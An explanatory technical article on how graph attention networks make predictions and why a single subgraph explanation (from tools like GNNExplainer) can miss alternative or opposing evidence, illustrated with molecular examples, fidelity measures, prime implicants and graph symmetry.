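# Several explanations for one prediction in graph attention networks

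## How graph attention networks make and explain a prediction

A graph attention network is a neural network for graph data, such as molecules, social networks or computer programs. It updates each node with a weighted average over the node's neighbours, and it learns how to set the weights. For a molecule, the output may be a class (mutagenic or not) or a number, such as solubility in water. People who rely on these predictions often want to know which atoms and bonds were responsible. An explanation usually highlights one part of the molecule, although other parts may account for the same prediction equally well.

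### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a molecular graph, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. Without its hydrogens, the small molecule acetamide has four nodes: a central carbon bonded to an oxygen, a nitrogen and a second carbon. Each node has a vector of numbers, called its node features, which may record the element or the electric charge. Edges can have features too, such as the type of bond. Software usually stores a bond as two directed edges, one in each direction, because information has to pass both ways.

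This passing of information is called message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides one layer of a graph network into three steps. The layer first computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current vectors. For each node, it then aggregates the messages from all neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Finally, an update function combines this aggregate with the node's old vector to give the new one. One layer carries information across one edge, so in acetamide the oxygen's features can affect the nitrogen's vector only after two layers.

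### One attention layer in numbers

Graph networks differ mostly in how they aggregate. Many give all neighbours equal weight. Graph attention networks, which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2018, learn unequal weights, and Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, revised the design into a version called GATv2. A GATv2 layer begins with a score for every edge from a neighbour j to a node i:

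e(i, j) = aᵀ LeakyReLU( W (hᵢ ‖ hⱼ) )

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two nodes, the sign ‖ joins them end to end, and the matrix W and the vector a are learned. LeakyReLU is a simple nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. The softmax function then turns the scores around node i into positive weights that sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(e(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(e(i, k)), with k running over all neighbours of i

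To compute the new vector of node i, the network multiplies each neighbour's vector by a learned matrix, takes a weighted sum of the results, and applies a nonlinear function to that sum.

Take the central carbon of acetamide and suppose that its three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let each neighbour's transformed vector be a single number, and leave out the last nonlinear function. (Many implementations also count a node among its own neighbours, which the example ignores.)

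| Neighbour | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Nitrogen | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Carbon | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2 | −0.18 |

The contributions add up to 1.22, the carbon's new value. Equal weights would have given 0.67.

A layer normally runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. A second head might score the same neighbours 0, 0 and 2 and so put 79 percent of its weight on the second carbon. With the same transformed values, its result would be −1.15. The layer can join the two results into a longer vector, (1.22, −1.15), or average them to 0.04, which no longer shows that the heads gave different results.

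GATv2 makes a small change that lets the attention weights express more. In the original design, two learned linear steps follow one another directly and are equivalent to a single step. Brody and colleagues proved that, as a result, all nodes must rank their neighbours in the same order within a given head. If one atom outranks another, it does so for every node that neighbours both. GATv2 removes this restriction by putting the nonlinear function between the two steps. On a synthetic task in which different nodes had to pick out different neighbours, the original network with one head could not fit even the training graphs, while GATv2 with one head reached 100 percent accuracy on the test graphs.

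After the last layer, the network has one vector per atom, but the task calls for one prediction per molecule. The network therefore pools these vectors into a single vector, which an ordinary neural network maps to the output. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, list the mean, the maximum and the sum as typical ways to pool. The choice matters when the prediction depends on how many copies of a chemical group a molecule contains, because a sum grows with that number and a mean can hide it. In their experiments on whole graphs, Longa and colleagues used a mean except where the label depended on the number of star-shaped structures in a graph, for which they used a sum.

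### Masks and subgraphs

Attention weights measure how one node mixes its neighbours in one head of one layer, which is narrower than an explanation of the prediction. Softmax makes the weights around a node sum to 1 whether or not that neighbourhood matters to the output. The oxygen in acetamide has a single neighbour, so in the simplified setting above, the edge into it has weight 1 in every head, whatever the network has learned. Ying and colleagues raised a related objection for networks that predict a label for each node. The attention values are the same for all these predictions, but an edge may matter to one node's label and not to another's.

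From here on, an explanation is a set of nodes and edges, or a score for each, that a method offers as the reason for one prediction on one input. An explanation made of scores between 0 and 1 is called a mask. Longa and colleagues distinguish soft masks, which allow any value in that range, from hard masks, which contain only zeros and ones. A threshold converts a soft mask into a hard one. For example, keeping only the edges with scores above 0.5 leaves a subgraph. The rest of the graph is the subgraph's complement.

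A post-hoc explainer computes a mask for the predictions of an already trained model, while a self-explaining model returns the mask together with the prediction. MEGAN, a graph attention network with several explanation channels (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022), is self-explaining. Designers have to build and train such a model for the purpose, which is a drawback if a good model is already in use, but they can train its explanations as well as its predictions.

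GNNExplainer (Ying et al., 2019) became the standard post-hoc explainer. It returns one mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. A molecule with 20 bonds has about a million possible sets of bonds, too many to try for every prediction, so GNNExplainer multiplies each edge by its number and uses gradient descent to find numbers that keep the probability of the original prediction high. A penalty on the sum of the mask keeps the explanation small, and another term pushes each number towards 0 or 1. Applying a threshold to the mask then gives the subgraph.

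### Sufficiency, necessity and fidelity

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. The two standard requirements for an explanation are sufficiency, which this search targets, and necessity. A part of the graph is a sufficient explanation if the model makes the same prediction when only that part is kept, and a minimal sufficient explanation if nothing can be removed from it without losing sufficiency. A part is a necessary set if removing it changes the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) links sufficiency to factual reasoning and necessity to counterfactual reasoning, and requires a good explanation to have both properties.

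Suppose a classifier calls a molecule mutagenic only if it contains both a carbon ring and a nitro group, which is a nitrogen with two oxygens. In a molecule with one of each, the ring and the nitro group together are a minimal sufficient explanation. If the explanation also includes an extra carbon, it is still sufficient but no longer minimal. The nitro group alone is necessary but not sufficient. A part can also be sufficient without being necessary, when something else in the graph supports the same class. If the output is a number instead of a class, someone has to choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same prediction.

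Fidelity scores turn the two requirements into measurements. Write G for the whole graph, S for the explanation, G ∖ S for the graph without it, and f for the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted on G. For a single explanation:

fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G ∖ S)

fidelity− = f(G) − f(S)

sparsity = 1 − |S| / |G|

In the last line, |S| and |G| count the elements of the explanation and of the graph, such as their edges. If a model's predicted probability for a 20-bond molecule is 0.90, falls to 0.30 without the four highlighted bonds, and is 0.85 with those four bonds alone, then fidelity+ is 0.60, fidelity− is 0.05 and sparsity is 0.80. High fidelity+ suggests that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and fidelity− near zero suggests that it is sufficient. Fidelity− is negative when the explanation alone produces a higher probability than the whole graph. The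 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) averages these quantities over a set of test graphs and also gives a coarser version that records changes in classification accuracy instead of probability. For regression, the size of the change in the predicted value replaces the drop in probability.

Fidelity means little without sparsity, because the complete graph, used as its own explanation, gets the maximum fidelity+, as *Zorro* (2021) notes, and a fidelity− of exactly zero. The 2020 survey therefore recommends comparing explainers at equal sparsity, for example by letting each select the same percentage of edges. Readers should also check each paper's definitions, because the labels vary. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses "fidelity+" for sufficiency and "fidelity−" for necessity, the opposite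 of the convention here.

GNNExplainer has scored poorly on measures of this kind. The survey reports that on BBBP, a dataset of real molecules, GNNExplainer had a fidelity+ of 0.106 at a sparsity of 0.7, compared with 0.121 for edges picked at random. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight post-hoc explainers on graph attention and graph convolutional networks. They counted how often deleting edges in the explainer's order lowered the output more than deleting them in random order, so a useless ranking should score about 0.5. GNNExplainer's edge rankings scored between 0.48 and 0.60 across four types of task, while Integrated Gradients, an older method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it counted ties as failures, and it covered predictions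 about nodes and edges but not whole graphs.

### What deletion does to the input

All of these scores depend on running the model on a graph with parts missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled for mutagenicity. The accepted explanation is the nitro group, which has two edges, whereas the training molecules are far larger. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on whole molecules to predict reliably from two isolated bonds. If its prediction changes, the explanation may be wrong, or the input may be too different from the training molecules. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) makes the same point about poor fidelity scores in general.

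Zheng and colleagues measured how much damage this does. They took datasets with a known correct explanation, gradually corrupted it by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones, and checked whether fidelity+ fell as the explanation got worse. A perfect measure would have a rank correlation of −1 with the distance from the correct explanation. On MUTAG with a graph convolutional network, fidelity+ had a correlation of only −0.19. Their remedy is to remove fewer edges at a time. They delete a random tenth of the explanation's edges for fidelity+, keep the explanation plus a random nine tenths of the other edges for fidelity−, and average over many draws. The correlation for fidelity+ on MUTAG then reached −1.00. The remedy failed in one of their eight combinations of dataset and network, and none of the eight used attention. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026)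 similarly tests sufficiency on sampled subgraphs that contain the explanation, instead of on the explanation alone.

A common shortcut for removing nodes and edges is to set their features to zero and leave the graph intact. Teufel and colleagues object that zero can be an ordinary feature value, in which case the model treats the element as present with that value rather than as absent.

Attention also complicates the removal of an edge, as *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) explains in detail. In the earlier example, the central carbon has a value of 1.22. If the edge from the oxygen is deleted from the graph, softmax shares the full weight between the two remaining neighbours, 0.73 for the nitrogen and 0.27 for the neighbouring carbon, and the value rises to 1.66. If the edge stays and only its message is set to zero, the other weights remain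 at 0.24 and 0.09 and the value falls to 0.55. The same edge therefore seems to lower the value under the first kind of removal and raise it under the second.

The difference persists in trained networks. Di Mauro and colleagues built edge rankings with each kind of removal and scored every ranking under both, using eleven combinations of dataset and network, eight with graph convolutional networks and three with GATv2. In nine of the eleven, each ranking had the higher fidelity under the kind of removal used to build it. They do not call either kind correct, since one tests the effect of removing a bond and the other the effect of blocking its message. Deleting a bond may leave a chemically implausible molecule, unlike those in the training data, and blocking messages can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

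## Why a single explanation can leave others out

One prediction can have several explanations in two senses. Alternative explanations are different parts of the graph, each sufficient for the same prediction. Complementary explanations are parts that account for the prediction only together. The ring and the nitro group in the earlier mutagenicity example are complementary, and so are a part of a molecule that raises its predicted solubility and another that lowers it. A single highlight can leave out explanations of either kind, usually without any sign that something is missing.

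### When either of two motifs is enough

A motif is a small pattern of nodes and edges, such as a chemical group. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 if a molecule contains motif A, motif B or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. In a molecule with both, keeping only A leaves the output at 0.95, so A is a sufficient explanation with a fidelity− of zero. Removing only A also leaves the output at 0.95, because B remains, so A's fidelity+ is zero too. The same holds for B, and the output falls to 0.05 only when both motifs are removed.

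Each motif is redundant evidence as long as the other is present, so removing A alone does not lower the output. But a reader who sees only A highlighted, with its perfect fidelity−, may well expect a drop, and a chemist who redesigned the molecule to get rid of A would gain nothing.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* requires an explanation to be necessary as well as sufficient, which rules out A alone and B alone. The two motifs together pass both tests, since the output is 0.95 with only them and 0.05 without them. But highlighting both motifs doesn't show that either one is enough, because a model that needs both would get the same highlight.

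Separate scores for the two motifs also do not show whether either motif is enough on its own. A common score is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output when a motif is added, taken over all orders in which the motifs could be added. If A is added first, the output rises from 0.05 to 0.95, a change of 0.90. If A is added after B, the output does not change. A's average is therefore 0.45. B's is also 0.45, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.90. The table compares this model with one that needs both motifs and one in which each motif adds a fixed amount.

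| Motifs present | A or B | A and B | Sum of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Only B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value of each motif | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, although removing A changes the output by 0, 0.90 and 0.45 respectively. They show that B matters, which highlighting A alone does not, but they don't distinguish between alternative and complementary roles for A and B.

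*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity in a road network, where the task is to explain a traffic jam at a junction. The edge explanation highlights two roads leading into the junction and two leading out, but it does not show which incoming road goes with which outgoing road. A planner could read it in two ways, each calling for a different overpass. To resolve this, *FlowX* scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges.

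### How alternatives multiply

The number of alternative explanations grows quickly with the number of motifs. Suppose the output is high if at least 3 of 6 motifs are present, and a molecule has all six. Any three motifs form a minimal sufficient explanation, and there are 20 ways to choose three out of six. Lowering the output requires removing at least four motifs, and there are 15 ways to choose four out of six, so there are 15 minimal necessary sets. An explainer that highlights three motifs has found one of the 20 sufficient sets, and removing those three leaves the output high because the other three are enough. If the rule is at least 10 of 20 motifs and all 20 are present, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal necessary sets.

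Each of the 15 necessary sets shares at least one motif with each of the 20 sufficient sets. In this example they must overlap, because a necessary set has four motifs, a sufficient set has three, and there are only six in total. In general, if a removal leaves any sufficient set intact, that set still supports the prediction and the prediction does not change. Changing the prediction therefore requires removing part of every sufficient set, which gives one condition for each set. A single sufficient explanation gives only one of these conditions, that the removal must include some of the highlighted part.

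Gui and colleagues tested their explainer on nine datasets, including Graph-SST2, which consists of about 70,000 sentences converted to graphs and labelled by sentiment. They trained one version of the explainer to find sufficient parts of a graph and another to find necessary parts. On sufficiency, their method beat most competitors on nearly all the datasets, with the clear exception of Graph-SST2, where a method that builds up its subgraph from nothing did better. Gui and colleagues suggest that these sentences contain redundant sentiment words, so one or two keywords are enough for the prediction, but many words must be removed before it changes. They offer this as a possible reason for one result and did not count the alternative explanations. Their networks did not use attention, but the suggested reason does not depend on how a network weights a node's neighbours.

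### Evidence for and against

So far, every motif has supported the prediction. But one part of a molecule might contribute +3 to a score while another contributes −2, for a total of +1. The two parts are complementary, because neither contribution alone gives +1. If an explainer records only the size of each contribution, scaled so that the largest is 1, the mask values are 1 and 0.67. A molecule with contributions of +3 and +2, and a total of +5, gets exactly the same mask. The mask doesn't show each part's polarity, which is whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Fidelity for regression also usually ignores the sign of the change.

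In classification, an explanation may leave out the opposing part entirely. If the model turns the score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of +1 becomes 0.73, while the +3 part alone gives 0.95 and the −2 part alone gives 0.12. As an explanation, the +3 part has a fidelity+ of 0.61 and a fidelity− of −0.22, both excellent. An explainer that searches for a small part with a high probability will return it and drop the rest. The reader does not learn that another part of the input counted against the class, or that the predicted probability would be much higher without it.

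*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses how GNNExplainer keeps positive evidence but drops both negative and irrelevant evidence, so the two cannot be told apart. For two classes, the paper derives a simple remedy, which is to run the explainer again with the other class as its target. The second run keeps the negative evidence and drops the positive. The two masks are complementary explanations of the same prediction, one showing the evidence for it and the other the evidence against it. With more than two classes, the remedy is less straightforward, because a network can learn evidence for each class separately from evidence against the others.

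Opposing evidence also invalidates the argument that every necessary set must overlap with every sufficient set. With a third part that contributes +1, the contributions are +3, −2 and +1, which total +2. The model predicts the positive class whenever the total is above zero, so the +1 part alone is sufficient. But removing the +3 part leaves −1 and changes the prediction, so the +3 part is a necessary set that does not overlap with this sufficient set. The argument depends on an intact sufficient set supporting the prediction whatever else remains in the graph, but here the −2 part outweighs the +1 part.

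### Prime implicants

The argument holds for a stricter kind of explanation, called a prime implicant explanation. This is a part of the graph that keeps the prediction the same no matter how much of the rest is added back, and that loses this guarantee if anything is removed from it. In the last example, the +3 part qualifies because the total stays positive with or without the other parts, but the +1 part does not, because adding the −2 part reverses the prediction. The idea comes from logic, and researchers have used it mostly for tables and images.

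*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) applies prime implicants to graphs and compares them with trivial explanations, its term for the smallest subgraphs that give the same prediction when kept alone. A prediction can have several of either kind. If motifs A and B in the first example have three bonds each, both are trivial explanations and prime implicants. If B has four bonds instead, only A is a trivial explanation, because it is smaller, but B is still a prime implicant. A search for the smallest explanation would therefore never return B, even though B is enough for the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary.

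Azzolin and colleagues' definitions apply to any graph classifier, including one with attention. They prove two results that connect prime implicants to the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. They measure sufficiency by changing the rest of the graph in many ways, and necessity by changing the explanation itself. An explanation has maximum sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and its necessity is above zero exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant. The second result extends the rule from the 3-of-6 example to cases with opposing evidence.

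Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, and by this measure a sensible explanation can score zero. For example, a classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge. In a graph with many edges, a single edge is then both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant. Its necessity is zero because the classifier still accepts the graph without it, so its faithfulness is also zero. Only an explanation that contains every edge has a necessity above zero.

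Trivial explanations can also fail to show what the model does. For example, the classifier that requires at least one edge and another that requires every node to have a neighbour both classify a triangle as positive. Any single edge is a trivial explanation for both, because an edge with its two end nodes satisfies both rules. But the prime implicants are the three single edges for the first rule and the three pairs of edges for the second, since one edge leaves the third node isolated. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph for which they agree, so even a complete list of trivial explanations could not distinguish them.

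The same happens in a task from their experiments, where the model decides whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. Take a graph with six red nodes and three blue. One red node alone satisfies the rule and gives the same answer, but the answer would change if two blue nodes were added back. A prime implicant needs three red nodes, enough to match all three blue ones. Any three of the six will do, which again gives 20 alternatives.

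### Size limits and single solutions

Most explainers return one small part of the graph by design. Many self-explaining networks train with a loss equal to the prediction error plus a penalty for the explanation's size. In one common version, the penalty is a constant λ times the share of edges that the explanation keeps. Suppose the molecule with motifs A and B has 20 bonds, three of them in each motif. The penalty is 0.15λ if the explanation keeps only A and 0.30λ if it keeps both, while the prediction error is the same. The loss is therefore lower for any positive λ if the network leaves one motif out.

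Azzolin and colleagues prove that several widely used losses reach their minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial, provided the network always predicts correctly and its mask contains only zeros and ones. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, but Azzolin and colleagues expect the result to extend to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer, because these have the same aim.

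A fixed limit on the number of bonds has a similar effect. At a sparsity of 0.8, an explainer can keep only four of the 20 bonds, enough for one of the motifs and one extra bond. Comparing explainers at equal sparsity, as the 2020 survey recommends, makes the comparison fair but can prevent one mask from showing both motifs.

Gradient descent pushes in the same direction. Let a and b be the mask values of the two motifs, and suppose that the output for the partly masked molecule is

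p = 0.05 + 0.90 × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

This agrees with the A-or-B rule whenever a and b are 0 or 1. A simplified version of GNNExplainer's loss is −log p + 0.3(a + b), where the size penalty's weight of 0.3 is arbitrary. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the output p is 0.86. Increasing a reduces −log p at a rate of 0.52 and adds to the penalty at a rate of 0.30, so gradient descent increases a. Increasing b adds to the penalty at the same rate but reduces −log p at a rate of only 0.21, because A already provides most of the output, so gradient descent decreases b. The gap between a and b widens with every step until A is fully kept and B is gone.

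If the search had started from a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, it would have ended with B. The starting values are usually random, so the motif the reader sees can depend on chance, particularly if the two motifs are symmetric copies of each other. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) reports that self-explaining networks can also give inconsistent explanations when trained from different random seeds.

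Some theoretical work assumes that there is only one explanation. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, train a substitute network that handles partly masked graphs better than the original. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the two networks almost surely have the same explanations. One assumption is that if the explanation of one graph is also contained in another graph, the second graph has the same explanation. The A-or-B model violates this assumption. Its explanation is A for a molecule with only A, and B for a molecule with only B. A molecule with both motifs contains both of these explanations, so its single explanation would have to be both A alone and B alone. Chen and colleagues consider their assumptions natural in many settings, but the proof does not cover models with this kind of redundant evidence.

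### Benchmarks with more than one right answer

Redundant evidence also causes problems when researchers test explainers against a known correct explanation, or ground truth. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, describe several ways such comparisons mislead. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, a network may need only part of a motif to predict correctly. An explainer that is faithful to the network will then return only that part, and the benchmark will score the explanation as incomplete.

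Faber and colleagues also describe a case with no correct subgraph. A network that has to tell motif A from motif B can predict the first class by default and the second only when it finds B. The network then doesn't use motif A, although the benchmark lists it as the explanation for the first class. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, cite the same work for the stronger conclusion that no method for explaining individual predictions can explain such a network faithfully. Faber and colleagues recommend synthetic benchmarks whose ground truth is known.

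Synthetic data alone does not remove the difficulty. One popular benchmark attaches house-shaped motifs to random graphs and treats the whole house, a square with a triangle on top, as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle on their own. An explainer that returns the triangle has therefore found a smaller sufficient explanation, yet it recovers only three of the house's six edges. The paper proposes finding the most compact motif that works for a given network and using it as the ground truth. This would be fairer to an explainer that returns the triangle, but it would still count only one explanation as correct.

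Other benchmarks accept several. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, present GraphXAI, a library of datasets and measures for testing explainers. They point out that most synthetic and real graphs have more than one correct explanation. In MUTAG, for instance, a carbon ring with an NH₂ group and a carbon ring with an NO₂ group both count as valid reasons to call a molecule mutagenic. Their accuracy score compares the explainer's answer P with every accepted explanation T and keeps the best match:

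accuracy = the largest value of |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T| over all accepted explanations T

The fraction is the number of elements that P and T share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If A and B are both accepted and have three bonds each, an explainer that returns either one scores 1, so it is not unfairly penalized for picking the "wrong" alternative. However, it gets no credit for finding the second alternative as well. An explainer that highlights both motifs in one mask scores only 3/6, or 0.5, unless the benchmark also accepts the combination.

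Accepting several answers can also cause a wrong explanation to be scored as correct. Agarwal and colleagues note that a trained network may have learned only one of the possible reasons, or a different one. If it has learned to detect A and ignores B, an explainer that returns B still gets a perfect score. To avoid such problems, they built ShapeGGen, a synthetic graph generator that is meant to produce data without redundant explanations.

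*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* avoids the problem in a similar way. One of its tests uses a version of the infection task, which is also one of the three experiments in the published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The network predicts how many steps a node is from an infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. Two equally short paths would explain the prediction equally well, so the paper tests only nodes with a unique path. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but good scores reveal little about how an explainer behaves when there are alternatives.

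### When one explanation is enough

Stopping at one explanation can be reasonable. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when a model predicts yes because some motif is present, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant, so the highlighted motif guarantees the prediction whatever else the graph contains. A chemist screening out compounds with toxic groups may need only one explanation, because one toxic group is enough to reject a compound.

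Completeness can also require a lot of computation, because finding and checking prime implicants generally means running the model on all possible subgraphs, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the graph. The explanation can also become too large to be useful. For the classifier that requires at least one edge, the most faithful explanation is the whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that aiming for prime implicants or maximum faithfulness is not always worthwhile.

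The guarantee applies to yes answers in tasks about the presence of a motif, but not to every prediction. For example, the earlier classifier that requires every node to have a neighbour outputs no for a graph of three nodes with a single edge, because the third node is isolated. Any of the three nodes is isolated when kept on its own, so each is an equally valid trivial explanation, even though a reader would expect the explanation to show the third node.

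A single sufficient explanation is also not enough for someone who wants to change the prediction, because it does not show the alternatives. A chemist who wants to make a promising compound harmless has to break every alternative, which means removing both motifs in the A-or-B example and four of the six in the 3-of-6 example. Someone checking whether a model relies on the wrong evidence has a similar problem, because even if the highlighted motif is acceptable, an unacceptable one elsewhere might have been enough by itself.

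Sometimes a short rule serves better than one subgraph or a list of them. The rule "any three of these six motifs" covers all 20 alternatives. Azzolin and colleagues built networks that pair a subgraph explanation with a simple linear model of the node features, with both parts trained together. On the task of comparing red and blue nodes, the linear part recovered the counting rule that subgraphs had failed to convey. Accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 percent without the subgraph part and fell to about 50 percent without the linear part. On another task, the label depended on whether a graph had both a cycle and at least two red nodes. The two parts were complementary there, and removing either cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 50 and 60 percent.

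## Interchangeable parts of a graph and arbitrary choices between them

Alternative explanations are sometimes exact copies of each other. The molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbons with nitro groups on opposite sides. If one nitro group is enough for a model to classify the molecule as mutagenic, the other is too, and nothing in the graph distinguishes them. In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) proved that any rule for returning one minimal explanation must choose arbitrarily between such copies, and measured how often common explainers do so.

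### Automorphisms and orbits

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a graph's nodes that leaves the graph unchanged. Each node takes the place of a node with the same features, and two nodes share an edge exactly when the nodes they replace do. A graph is symmetric if it has an automorphism other than the one that leaves every node in place. The orbit of an edge is the set of edges that automorphisms can move it to, and the orbit of a node is defined the same way.

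Without hydrogens, dinitrobenzene has 12 atoms and 12 bonds. Suppose the model treats single and double bonds the same. Turning the molecule end to end swaps the nitro groups, and turning it over swaps the two sides of the ring. The two oxygens of either nitro group can also be swapped independently. These moves combine into 16 automorphisms, which divide the bonds into four orbits. The scores in the table are invented for the example.

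| Orbit | Number of bonds | Score of each bond |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen to oxygen | 4 | 0.9 |
| Ring carbon to nitrogen | 2 | 0.6 |
| Ring bonds next to a nitro group | 4 | 0.3 |
| Other ring bonds | 2 | 0.1 |

### Why the network cannot separate them

A message-passing layer applies the same learned function to every node and its neighbours, regardless of the order in which the software lists them. The two nitrogens start with the same features, and each has two oxygens and a carbon as neighbours, so they have equal vectors after the first layer. The same is true of all other interchangeable atoms. Each later layer therefore starts from matching inputs, and the vectors stay equal through the last layer.

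*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025), a paper about generating molecules, gives a short general proof that all nodes in an orbit have the same vector. The proof uses permutation equivariance, which means that renumbering the input's nodes renumbers the output in the same way and changes nothing else. An automorphism is a renumbering that leaves the input unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged too. This is possible only if each node has the same vector as the node it is mapped to.

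Attention does not change this. In Brody and colleagues' equations, an attention layer also applies the same function to each node and its neighbours. If the two oxygens next to one nitrogen score 1 and the carbon scores 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The other nitrogen has the same scores and weights, whatever the network has learned. Adding attention heads does not distinguish the two nitrogens, because each head treats them identically. GATv2 allows different nodes to rank their neighbours differently, but only when the nodes' own vectors differ.

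The same reasoning applies to a network that returns several masks. If it computes them by message passing, it cannot show one nitro group in the first mask and the other group in the second, because each mask must give both groups equal scores. The input must first distinguish the two groups. Graph transformers, for instance, often add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's position in the graph. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) notes that its transformer is permutation-equivariant if and only if these encodings are.

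Many post-hoc explainers also treat interchangeable parts equally. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that renumbering the input should renumber a faithful explanation in the same way. They prove that several gradient methods meet this requirement, although Integrated Gradients and similar methods also need a symmetric baseline input.

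GNNExplainer is an exception because its mask can be asymmetric. In one molecule tested by Xu and colleagues, it gave two interchangeable nitro groups total scores of 3.515 and 1.198, even though the model's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were bitwise identical.

### How a fixed number of edges splits an orbit

Explainers often report the k edges with the highest scores. With the scores in the table, k = 4 gives all four nitrogen-oxygen bonds, and k = 6 adds both carbon-nitrogen bonds. At k = 5, the software has to choose between the two carbon-nitrogen bonds, which have equal scores, and it typically takes whichever comes first in its list of edges. At k = 2, it has to choose two of the four nitrogen-oxygen bonds. If the list keeps each nitro group's bonds together, the explanation shows both nitrogen-oxygen bonds from one group and none from the other.

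Every orbit in dinitrobenzene has an even number of bonds, so any report with an odd number of bonds must split an orbit. With these scores, reports with k = 2 or k = 8 bonds also split an orbit.

Xu and colleagues give a general test that uses only the graph and the scores. Let t be the k-th highest score, and let m be the number of edges that score above t. The report must then include k − m of the edges that score exactly t. It can avoid splitting an orbit if and only if k − m is the combined size of some of the orbits with that score. At k = 8, m is 6 and the report must include two more edges, but the only orbit at that score has four. If the carbon-nitrogen bonds also scored 0.3, m would be 4, and the report could add the orbit of four ring bonds. Simple sorting might still take some edges from each orbit instead.

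Applying an automorphism to a reported set gives another set that the model must treat in the same way. But when a set splits an orbit, not every selection of the same size is equivalent to it. For example, there are six ways to choose two of the four nitrogen-oxygen bonds. Two of them take both bonds from one nitro group, and four take one bond from each group. No automorphism maps one kind of selection to the other, so the model may well respond differently to them.

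A threshold avoids the problem when scores are exactly equal, because it keeps or drops all the tied edges together. Xu and colleagues point out that the original GNNExplainer code uses a threshold, whereas PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, keeps the k highest-scoring edges. The underlying PyTorch function can return any of the tied elements, and its selection may differ between a CPU and a GPU.

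### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns whether a rule for choosing explanations can return a single explanation, ensure that it is minimal, and be neutral, meaning that renumbering the nodes renumbers the rule's choice in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that a rule can have all three properties on a given graph if and only if the graph has a minimal valid explanation that every automorphism leaves unchanged. "Valid" can mean passing any test based on the model's outputs, such as sufficiency.

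To see why, suppose one nitro group is enough for the prediction and a rule highlights the left one. Now renumber the atoms so that the two groups swap numbers. A neutral rule must follow the renumbering, so the highlight moves to the other group. But the swap is an automorphism, so the renumbered graph is identical to the original, and a rule with a single answer must return the same set as before. The highlighted set must therefore stay the same under the swap, which rules out either nitro group alone. Conversely, if some minimal explanation stays the same under every automorphism, the rule can return that one.

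Symmetry causes the conflict only when the copies are alternative explanations. If the prediction requires both nitro groups, the pair is the only minimal sufficient explanation, and swapping the groups leaves the pair unchanged. There is also no conflict if the prediction requires only the carbon ring.

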